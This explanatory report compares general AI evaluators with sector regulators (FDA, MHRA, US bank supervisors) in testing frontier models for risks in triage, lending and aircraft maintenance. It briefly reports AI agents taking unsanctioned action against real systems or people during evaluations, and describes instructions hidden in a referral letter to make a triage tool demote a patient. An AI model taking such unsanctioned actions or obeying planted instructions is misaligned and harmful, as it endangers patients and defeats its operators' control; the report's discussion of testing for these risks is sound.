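# Who should evaluate frontier AI models for sector-specific risks: general AI evaluators or domain regulators

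## Who evaluates AI models, and what is a sector-specific risk?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most are large language models, according to RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, and developers often train them with very large amounts of computing power. A hospital, a bank and an aircraft repair shop can all use the same model, and all three operate under laws meant to prevent injury and loss. A sector-specific risk is a possible harm whose likelihood or severity depends on the conditions of a particular sector. For example, a number invented by a model would be a nuisance in a marketing draft but could cause a crash if it appeared in instructions for tightening an aircraft's engine bolts.

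Two kinds of body could test for these harms. General AI evaluators test AI models across many uses. Domain regulators are public authorities with legal powers over one sector, and most are much older than these models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Four in five of the governing bodies it mapped had mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

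### The two kinds of body

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the federal measurement and standards agency. The center took a new name in 2026, and its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the focus of its security evaluations. METR, a private research institute in Berkeley, specializes in testing whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. None of the three can compel a developer to hand over a model. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab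 and colleagues mapped, only the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

Domain regulators have much stronger powers than general AI evaluators, but over a much narrower field. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device, including software, off the market until its maker supplies adequate evidence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency can examine a US national bank's records and order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve an aircraft design before that type enters service, and it certifies repair shops. The US road safety regulator crashes cars with dummies aboard into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A general AI evaluator may test just as carefully, but it does not set standards that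 developers have to meet.

Domain regulators differ by sector in how far their powers extend up the supply chain to the company that trained the model, and those powers are changing. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let 12 sector regulators designate and regulate "critical suppliers", according to ADS Group's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical commentary on an amendment the government tabled in October, Smith (2026) points out that the developer of a model used by an energy company could then count as a critical supplier.

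### Models, products and uses

A model is the trained system before anyone builds anything around it. Schwab and colleagues trace "general-purpose AI" as a legal idea to the EU's AI Act, which requires that such a model can perform many distinct tasks and that others can integrate it into further systems. A product is the model together with whatever a company adds, such as standing instructions, documents to search, links to other software, an interface, and limits on what people may ask. A use is what particular people do with that product in a particular place.

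The model developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the company or institution that builds the model into a product or service, or uses it in its work. Makers usually state a product's purpose, called its intended use, and that statement often determines whether a regulator has any power over the product.

Suppose three customers build on one developer's frontier model. A medical software firm makes a triage tool for emergency departments that uses a nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs to suggest how soon a doctor should see the patient. A bank makes a lending assistant that summarizes loan applications and drafts a recommendation to lend or refuse. An aircraft maintenance company gives its mechanics an assistant that finds the right passage in the manuals and turns it into a checklist for the job.

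If the developer updates the model, all three products may behave differently, but if the hospital connects its triage tool to the laboratory's computer system, only that tool changes. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published under its earlier name, includes changes of this second kind among the reasons to test a system again, such as a new link to web search or other software, or extra training for a specific domain. The use can also vary while the product stays the same. In one emergency department, the nurse makes her own judgment before looking at the screen, while in another, which is short of staff, a receptionist follows whatever the screen shows.

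Schwab and colleagues observe that training establishes a model's capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. The triage firm, for example, would have no reason to find out whether its model can write malicious software. They therefore distinguish between governing AI by what a class of models can do and governing it by what people use an application for. General AI evaluators mostly take the first approach and domain regulators the second.

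### Evaluation, validation and certification

People often use these three words loosely for any sort of testing, though they name different activities with different results.

Model evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, apart from any one product built on it. No one has to specify the model's intended use beforehand. An evaluator might ask the model a set of questions, have it try to break into a simulated computer system, or have specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from it. The result is a measurement, such as the share of tasks the model completed.

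Validation means showing with evidence that a product or model is fit for a stated use, so here somebody does have to say. For the triage tool, the maker would specify which patients it covers, who reads its suggestions and what they decide on the strength of them. It would then run the tool on records from departments like the ones it hopes to sell to, compare the suggestions with the judgment of experienced clinicians or with what became of the patients, and fix in advance how many missed emergencies would be too many. Evidence gathered on adults would say little about infants. (The vocabulary shifts between fields. AISI also writes of "validating" a test, meaning a check that the test is a fair stand-in for the real danger, and in banking a "model" can be a simple statistical formula for credit scores.)

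Certification is a formal decision by an authority, or by a body acting for it, that a product meets the rules. The decision has legal effect, and someone is accountable for it. A good validation study isn't enough for certification, because the authority still has to accept the study and apply its rules to the result.

AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that the science was too young for independent evaluations to act as certification, in the sense of confident assurance that a system is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviewed the literature and interviewed developers, evaluation companies and academics. It found that evaluations were useful but could not on their own determine whether products built on a model were safe, as ITPro reported in *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Both judgments are a few years old, and the methods have since advanced.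 But even with better methods, a test of the model alone leaves out the people and setting involved in its use, such as the nurses and patients in a clinic.

### Errors in use and outside threats

Sector-specific risks are of two kinds. An error in use is harm from a model failing while doing a job in the sector, and an outside threat is harm from a model's abilities being used against the sector. The three products include examples of both.

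| Product | Error in use | Outside threat to the same sector |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage tool | The tool rates a heart attack with unusual symptoms as non-urgent, and the patient waits | Criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records for ransom |
| Bank's lending assistant | The assistant misreads the irregular income of self-employed applicants, and the bank refuses people who would have repaid | Thieves use a model to find a flaw in payment software and send money out of accounts |
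| Aircraft maintenance assistant | The assistant gives the bolt-tightening value for a different variant of the aircraft, and a mechanic applies it | Attackers use a model to get into maintenance records and mark overdue inspections as done |

Errors in use depend heavily on the setting. To use invented figures, suppose the triage tool rates one in 100 real emergencies too low. In a department where the nurse judges every patient independently and catches nine out of ten of those mistakes, about one emergency in 1,000 waits too long. If staff simply follow the tool, one in 100 does, so harm is ten times as frequent with the same model and product.

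Outside threats depend mainly on what the model can do. Attackers don't need to touch the hospital's triage tool or use the model inside it, so a hospital that has never bought any AI is just as exposed. Ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays, is older than frontier models. SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* mentions an attack that affected London hospitals as one of the reasons for the UK bill. The concern is that a capable model could let more people mount such attacks, and do so faster. AISI evaluated Claude Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had judged too dangerous to release. CEPA reports that the institute warned that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure.

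The word "mainly" allows that the sector also affects the risk. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), noted that AI can help defenders by finding weaknesses first, but that this protects key services only if someone can identify the affected systems and install the fixes. A hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner to install a fix in the middle of a clinic, so the same attacking ability could do more damage there than in an office that can update its computers overnight.

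Some risks are hard to classify as either errors in use or outside threats. An attacker might hide instructions in a referral letter so that the triage tool reads them and moves a patient down the queue. This harm requires both a hostile outsider and a product that accepts referral letters. AI agents, systems that carry out sequences of actions by themselves, complicate the distinction in another way because they can cause harm without an attacker. Schwab and colleagues cite AISI's record of nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An agent that deletes a hospital's records while doing the hospital's own paperwork has made an error in use, but one that breaks into the hospital's systems while working on an unrelated task is an outside threat, even if no person intended the break-in.

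The division matters for testing because evidence of the two sorts of risk is found in different places. To find the missed heart attacks, a tester needs the finished product, patient records and some knowledge of how nurses work under pressure. The product's maker and the hospital have most of this, and a medical regulator already deals with both. A general evaluator that has only the model can check its medical knowledge but can't observe the ward.

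To find out whether a model could help someone attack the hospital, a tester needs access to the model, preferably before release, and people who know how to attack computer systems. AISI adds that working out how harm could occur often requires highly sensitive information about the people who might cause it. Few sector authorities have this information. They also usually start from a submitted product and its stated intended use, and a criminal using a general model provides neither.

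Even so, neither kind of risk falls entirely to one kind of body. If a model tends to misread tables, it can misread them in lab reports, bank statements and maintenance manuals, and three regulators may each discover the problem separately. An evaluator who measures a model's hacking skill still has to learn from someone which hospital systems matter most.

### Responsibility, expertise and access

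Any arrangement between the two kinds of body has to divide three things.

Responsibility covers who must test, who decides what the results mean, and who answers for a wrong decision. These can be different bodies. The Commons committee holds that government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts, with researchers informing its decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that AISI has world-class technical capacity but remains disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Linking testing too closely to decisions also draws objections. A US executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), criticizes it for letting the director of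 the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it.

Expertise here means at least two kinds of knowledge that one person seldom has. The first is knowing how to draw out a model's full abilities, how to get past its safeguards, and how a test can mislead. The second is detailed knowledge of the sector, such as which symptoms nurses tend to overlook and which entries in a maintenance log mechanics actually read. Evaluators can hire or borrow people with either kind, but that costs money. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to ABC News, and it has no permanent director.

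Testers can have different degrees of access to a model. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends a shared vocabulary of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read the outputs. With white-box access, a tester can examine the model's internal workings. Grey-box access is somewhere in between, for instance access to a version with some safeguards switched off. It also matters when testers get access, and developers or governments can withdraw access they have granted voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI lost early access to new US models for 17 days in autumn 2026 after a request from the White House to the developers. To evaluate errors in use, a tester also needs access to patient records, loan files and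 maintenance logs. Hospitals, banks and repair shops hold these, often under duties of confidentiality, and an agreement with a model developer does not give the tester access to them.

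## How do medical device regulators validate software?

Medical device regulators get most of their evidence from the companies seeking to sell the devices. In the United States, the maker gathers the patient records, runs the studies and sends the results to the FDA, whose staff usually review the tests without repeating them. The agency therefore relies on the maker to describe what the product does and keep it working that way, which is hard when the product runs on another company's general-purpose AI model.

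### From intended use to surveillance after sale

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, a program that transcribes clinical notes would probably fall outside the FDA's oversight, but if it also suggested diagnoses, the FDA could regulate that function.

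The law also excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions. One factor the FDA considers is whether the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's advisory. The maker of the emergency triage tool might claim this exclusion because a nurse reads every suggestion, but the FDA would probably still treat the tool as a device. A nurse who sees only an urgency rating and has 30 people waiting can't review much of the basis for it.

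The risk class comes next. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes Class I devices as low risk, Class II as moderate risk and Class III as high risk. Ordinary bandages are in Class I, and implanted pacemakers are in Class III.

A device's class largely determines its route to market. Makers can sell most Class I devices without asking the FDA first. For most Class II devices, they file a premarket notification, called a 510(k), to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no such predecessor, the maker can request De Novo classification, in which the FDA creates a new device type to which later makers can compare their own devices. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route,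 which requires the maker to show directly that the device is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials.

AI products can use the 510(k) route too. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA accepts that a device with AI can be substantially equivalent to one without it, provided the two have the same intended use and the AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a language model, through this route in December 2025, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such submissions. UpDoc used the language model to hold conversations but followed a fixed protocol, with a clinician supervising.

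The draft guidance recommends that makers submit a risk assessment, a description of the data and of how they built the model, and the results of performance validation. The FDA also wants to know whether the device benefits people of different races, sexes and ages similarly. In practice, the clinical evidence has often been limited. A study in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2025 examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market. *Navigating FDA's AI Revolution*, a consultancy's blog post, reports that 55.9% of them had clinical performance studies and only 12 had evidence from a randomized trial. Many AI devices analyze medical images, and testing them on stored scans with known diagnoses is a good way to measure their performance. Such a test would be less informative for the triage tool, because its effect depends on what the nurse does with the suggestion.

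Once a device is on sale, its maker must tell the FDA if the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. This works only if someone connects the injury to the device. If a patient whom the tool rated non-urgent has a heart attack in the waiting room, the hospital may record the heart attack without mentioning the software. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association has told the FDA that gaps remain in monitoring devices in real clinical settings, and it wants injury reporting to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms.

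### Approving changes in advance

A maker that significantly changes a device normally has to file a new submission with the FDA. This works better for an infusion pump than for a program that its maker wants to retrain every few months. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, describing each change it expects to make, the tests the changed device must pass, and the risks the change could bring. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

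The triage tool's maker might plan to adjust the urgency threshold twice a year, using recent records from hospitals that have bought the tool. It would commit to installing a new version only if it missed no more emergencies than the old one on an agreed set of cases. Innolitics compares this to test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before code, with the FDA approving the tests. Extending the tool to infants, whose normal pulse and breathing rates are different, would change whom it is for, so it would probably need a new submission.

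Covington notes that the first of these plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorized them and the FDA wrote guidance. Makers of generative AI devices may likewise learn from the FDA's individual decisions what it will accept, long before it publishes a policy.

### Notified bodies in the European Union

The European Union leaves device certification to notified bodies, usually private firms that national authorities designate and supervise, rather than to a central agency. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the maker of any device above the lowest risk class hires a notified body to audit its quality system and review the technical file and clinical evidence. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the maker can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the Union. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls above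 the lowest class, so the triage tool would need a certificate, and its maker would have to take significant changes back to the notified body.

A system of notified bodies can draw on more assessors than a single agency employs. But device manufacturers choose and pay their assessors, and each notified body has to find its own staff who understand language models.

### How a general model strains the procedure

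A few thousand well-chosen chest X-rays can represent what a program that looks for pneumonia will receive in use. The triage tool, however, receives whatever a nurse types. The notes may contain local abbreviations, a translation of a patient's own words, or a question about a drug dose that has nothing to do with triage. No test set can cover all of this, and it is hard to confine the tool to its intended use when a user can ask for something else.

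A language model can also give different answers to the same question. If the tool underrates a particular heart attack one time in 20, a tester who runs that case once has a 95% chance of missing the error. Some questions have no single right answer, and some errors are hard to recognize. In a 2024 summary of the FDA's concerns, the Norwegian Directorate of Health mentions a device that summarizes a consultation and inserts a diagnosis that nobody discussed.

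The change control plan is also difficult to apply, because the company that changes the model may not be the company that wrote the plan. The triage firm can specify its own updates but not the model developer's, and it often knows little about the model's design or training data. It could negotiate a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of updates, as Innolitics advises, but that works only if the developer agrees to keep the old version running. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that US quality rules require new verification after release when the design changes, but a generative AI product's performance may drift without any distinct change.

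### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA's fullest response to these difficulties is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA proposes no policy changes in it and leaves open whether its current legal authority would cover the ideas discussed.

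The agency would continue to regulate devices and not generative AI as such. What it would evaluate is the finished product as users receive it, and "not the foundation model standing alone", in words that Innolitics quotes from the paper. (A foundation model is the general model underneath. The FDA also floats a confidential "master file" in which a developer could describe its model to the agency.)

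#### Two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function of a device on two axes, one for how independently the function acts and one for the harm, from limited to severe, that could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, lists four levels of independence: information that directs no action, such as a score for the risk of future heart trouble; information that directs an action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care; action under a health professional's supervision; and fully autonomous action. Lenz compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm, which device makers already estimate under the international standard ISO 14971.

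The FDA's examples show that information alone can be high-risk. The FDA ranks advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash as low-risk and advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain as high-risk. Among autonomous functions, it ranks prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The agency would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it count as less directive. It would consider whole conversations as well as single answers, since a chat that begins with general information can end in an instruction. It is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to recognize a bad answer. It would also treat a tool that sends everyone to the emergency department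 as harmful.

Covington finds that the FDA does not say which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence it would want for each region of the grid, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. A maker could therefore place a product on both axes and still not know which studies to pay for.

#### Competency assessment

Before a device goes on sale, the FDA would assess its "competency", an idea borrowed from medical training. Examiners test medical students on a selection of cases and supervisors watch new doctors at work, but no one expects to test them on every possible case. The device assessment would consist of benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation.

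Benchmarking means running the finished device through large numbers of test cases without involving patients. The FDA suggests ten elements, and a maker would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. Three cover safety, four cover clinical proficiency, two cover whether performance holds up across different wordings and groups of people, and one covers how AI agents behave. The maker would set the methods and passing scores before testing. Any person or language model that scores the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. The FDA also warns that with public test sets, the answers may have been in a model's training data, scores may already be bunched near the top, and the cases may not resemble real patients.

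Arnold & Porter reports that the agency is considering whether qualified third parties could run parts of the assessment or maintain the test sets. A general AI evaluator could conceivably do this work, but it would need clinicians to write and score the cases.

Clinical confirmation is meant to show what benchmarking can't, such as how the device fits into the work of a clinic. The FDA describes five approaches, which Innolitics presents in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

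- In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on records of real patients, with some synthetic cases where records are scarce.
- In a shadow deployment, the device runs in a working clinic but its outputs stay hidden from the people providing care.
- In standardized patient interactions, trained actors play the patients.
- In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the device handled real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers are the device's.
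- In a prospective study, researchers follow patients while the device is in use, sometimes in a randomized trial.

The FDA does not expect a prospective study of every device. When no single answer is correct, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median practicing clinician. These standards differ, because a tool that only matches the median clinician will miss about as many emergencies as that clinician does.

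Lenz regards the two stages as essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. She also points out that a passing score should follow from the device's design requirements, but the FDA has not discussed how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary.

### The triage tool under the proposed framework

The triage tool would probably fall under information that directs an action on the activity axis, because staff act on its suggestions. It would move up to supervised action if the maker let it reorder the queue by itself, with a nurse able to reverse the change. It belongs near the severe end of the consequences axis because a patient with a heart attack could die waiting. Ratings that are too high also do harm by pushing other sick people down the queue.

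The FDA has not said what evidence such a position would require, so any list of that evidence, including benchmark tests, is a reasoned guess.

| Group of elements | What the maker might test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the tool recognizes a heart attack without chest pain, admits when the notes are too sparse for a rating, and ignores instructions hidden in a referral letter |
| Clinical proficiency | Whether it follows current triage guidelines, asks for a missing blood pressure, and notices an impossible pulse reading |
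| Generalizability | Whether the rating stays the same when a nurse rewords the note or the maker repeats the run, and whether it is equally accurate for men and women |
| Agentic conduct | Nothing, unless the tool can also act, for example by ordering blood tests |

The maker could then run the tool on past records and compare its ratings with what happened to the patients. To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than one emergency in 100, the maker needs about 300 emergencies with no misses. If one visit in 20 is an emergency, the maker needs records of about 6,000 visits, and more if the tool misses any. The FDA acknowledges that sample sizes are a problem and has asked for advice on them.

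A shadow deployment would come next, to test how well the tool performs on notes written in a hurry. Neither this study nor the one before it would show whether nurses catch the tool's mistakes, because no nurse acts on a rating in either. Because the consequences are so severe, the FDA might well ask for a prospective study in a few departments. A department that lets a receptionist act on the tool's ratings would be using the same software outside the conditions studied.

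### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA has also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for declining performance.

Innolitics favors the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one set of patients, while monitoring after sale is ongoing and can catch failures nobody foresaw. The consultancy sells services to device makers, which would save money under such a policy, but its point about versions is sound for a product whose underlying model may change several times a year. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been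 reluctant to use this option.

The value of the bargain depends on the kind of monitoring. Suppose a hospital sees 6,000 emergency patients a month, of whom 300 are real emergencies, and clinicians review a random 1% of the tool's ratings. They would review 60 patients a month, including about three real emergencies. If a model update doubled the tool's misses from one in 100 emergencies to two, reviewers would find a miss about once every 17 months, during which the tool would miss about 100 emergencies. Repeating the benchmarks would expose such an update much faster, because the maker can run thousands of emergency cases overnight. But it would not detect a change in the hospital's patients or in how staff use the tool. To detect those changes, reviewers would have to search for likely misses, such as patients the tool rated non-urgent who ended up in intensive care, and only the hospital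 has those records.

The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among device makers, clinicians, hospitals and others. In comments reported by MedTech Dive, AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed prescriptive new monitoring requirements for AI devices, arguing that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms".

### Responses to the paper

The comment period ended on October 19, 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using two axes but asks for objective criteria, with worked examples, for placing a device on them. It warns that makers will otherwise describe similar devices differently and design products to stay just inside a boundary. The triage tool supports this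 concern, since a small change in how it handles the queue would shift its position on the axes. The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. It also opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. This argument is persuasive for benchmarking but weaker for monitoring, which depends on evidence from hospitals.

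Some people want a much stricter approach than anything in the paper. According to the FDA's summary of a 2024 advisory committee meeting, one speaker, Dr. Steinbrook, said the agency should presume that some generative AI devices are Class III or create more rigorous routes for them.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that in early November the FDA was still planning to develop a policy. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, and notes that key guidance on AI devices came years after a first discussion paper in 2019.

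### The UK National Commission

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on September 10, 2026. It concluded that current rules suit products that change little and can be assessed at a single point in time.

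Its main remedy is staged authorization, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) likens to learner drivers' L-plates. A new product would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorization by performing safely. This resembles the trade that the FDA is considering, but exposes fewer patients while the uncertainty is greatest. The early sites would be healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Results from a well-prepared hospital may therefore overstate how well a product will work in less prepared ones, which is one reason to continue monitoring after full authorization, as the commission recommends. It also wants the MHRA to be able to authorize planned changes in advance.

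Unlike the American provider groups, the commission wants makers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each to have distinct duties. Contracts between maker and provider would set out who controls which risks. For the triage tool, the maker might promise to retest after every model update, and the hospital might promise that a trained nurse reads each rating. The model developer is not a party to that contract, so the maker would need a separate contract with the developer that requires notice of updates.

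The commission also found that makers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, the lowest risk class. As a result, little is known about the products' risks and benefits to patients. HTN reports that the commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a revised classification system, and thinks some of these products may need more than self-registration before use. Makers of harmless software would have to spend time and money on extra checks, so the commission asks for a proportionate approach to low-risk devices. It also recommends fines for makers that break the rules.

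The commissioners also considered a paper on future AI systems that might match health professionals in many domains, and agreed that regulation should prepare for such systems now, according to the MHRA's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*. The commission can only advise. When the MHRA published the commission's recommendations, it said in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that a cross-government response would follow separately.

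## How do financial regulators check the models that banks use?

A US bank can usually start using a new credit model without asking a regulator first. The bank validates the model itself, and government examiners later judge how well it did so. A medical device maker, by contrast, often needs a decision from the FDA or a notified body before it can sell its product. (Banks do need approval for a few models, such as those that some large banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold.)

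Regulators send examiners to inspect banks. To check a bank's models, examiners typically ask for a list of them, choose some that matter to the bank's finances, read the validation reports, and find out whether the bank fixed the reported problems. They seldom rerun the tests, because they mainly want to know whether the bank can catch its own errors.

A bank that builds its own credit model already has the applications, decisions and repayment records, whereas the maker of the emergency triage tool would have to ask hospitals for such records. The weakness of the arrangement is that the people who check the model work for the bank, which earns money from the loans the model approves.

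### The parts of validation

A bank's traditional models turn data into a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise US banks. Their joint *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how to check these traditional models.

Validators first check a model's conceptual soundness, which is whether its design and data make sense for its purpose. For a credit model, they might ask why it gives so much weight to how long a borrower has held a job, or whether data from years of low unemployment apply to a recession. The agencies accept that some models are hard to assess from theory. For those, they suggest measuring which inputs most affect the results or comparing the model with others.

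Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Back-testing, a common form, does this for past periods. The bank sets limits on how far predictions may miss, and it may adjust or rebuild the model if a miss is large or persistent.

Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model. A model built on data from salaried borrowers may perform worse once the bank starts lending to freelancers, even if its code hasn't changed. The bank might then add a manual correction, called an overlay, while it works on a better version.

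All of this depends on "effective challenge", the agencies' term for critical analysis by experts who have technical knowledge, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get things changed. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw but can't delay a profitable product provides little effective challenge. The agencies care more about the rigor of the review than about the reviewers' position on the organization chart. Internal auditors may then check that the whole process works, generally without repeating the validation.

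Validation normally comes before first use, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. In such cases, they recommend that the bank tell the people involved about the model's limitations and consider controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

### A worked back-test

Suppose a model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers (3%) will default within a year, but 380 do. If defaults are independent, their number has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, so the excess of 80 is about 4.7 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess that large less than once in 100,000 years, so the bank should conclude that the model is wrong.

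Defaults are rarely independent, however. When a large employer closes, many of its workers miss payments at about the same time. Suppose the true default rate averages 3% but moves with the economy, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. That adds variation with a standard deviation of 50 loans, bringing the combined standard deviation to √(17² + 50²), or about 53. The excess of 80 is now only 1.5 standard deviations, and an excess at least that large would happen about one year in 15.

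The 380 defaults could therefore mean that the model is faulty or that it was an ordinary bad year. The validator has to argue for one explanation, and an examiner can ask whether the bank chose its assumption about the economy before or after seeing the result.

A correct total can also hide errors. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% risk of default and 300 default, its total is correct. But if 120 of the defaults are among 2,000 self-employed borrowers and 180 are among 8,000 employees, the true rates are 6% and 2.25%, so the model was wrong about both groups. Validators can find this error by testing each group separately, but they can't observe what would have happened to applicants whom the bank refused. If a model overestimates the risk of lending to self-employed people, the bank will refuse many who would have repaid, and its records will contain little evidence of the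 mistake.

### Why free text is harder to check

The bank can compare its lending assistant's recommendations with later repayments for the loans it makes. But the assistant also writes summaries, which aren't predictions, so no later event shows whether they were right. Suppose the assistant leaves out an applicant's car loan, the loan officer approves the application and the borrower repays. The bank's records would contain a good loan and no sign of the error. If the borrower defaults instead, the omission may have led the officer to approve a bad loan, or the borrower may have defaulted for another reason, such as illness.

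The bank would need substitutes for the back-test. Staff could compare 500 summaries with the full applications. If they found serious mistakes in ten, the error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3.6%. But reviewers may disagree about which omissions are serious, and the error rate doesn't measure how many bad decisions result. The bank could also change "employed" to "self-employed" in an application, keep the income the same, and see whether the recommendation changes, or run one application 20 times to see how much the answer varies. These tests are useful, but none gives a single comparison like 380 actual defaults against a predicted 300.

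Timing is another difficulty, because a borrower may take a year or more to default. If the developer has replaced the model by then, the bank learns only how well the old version performed. Conceptual soundness is also harder to assess when another company trained the model, so the bank has to rely more on testing the finished assistant.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

US guidance on banks' models is much older than language models. The OCC issued guidance on credit scoring in 1997. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly published broader guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted the joint guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

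SR 11-7 was formally guidance, but many banks treated it as mandatory. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies must send such rules to Congress, which can overturn them.

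Small banks had particular trouble with the guidance. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year, and that examiners would not criticize a bank solely for how often it validated them, provided its approach suited its risks. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the OCC was correcting earlier misinterpretations.

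On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the current guidance, SR 26-2. They expect it to be most relevant to banking organizations with more than $30 billion in assets, which excludes the great majority of US banks. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

SR 26-2 is explicitly non-binding, and examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the broad legal standard for dangerous banking. An examiner therefore couldn't object to a missing back-test simply because the guidance recommends one, but could object if the bank was making large loans based on a model nobody had tested.

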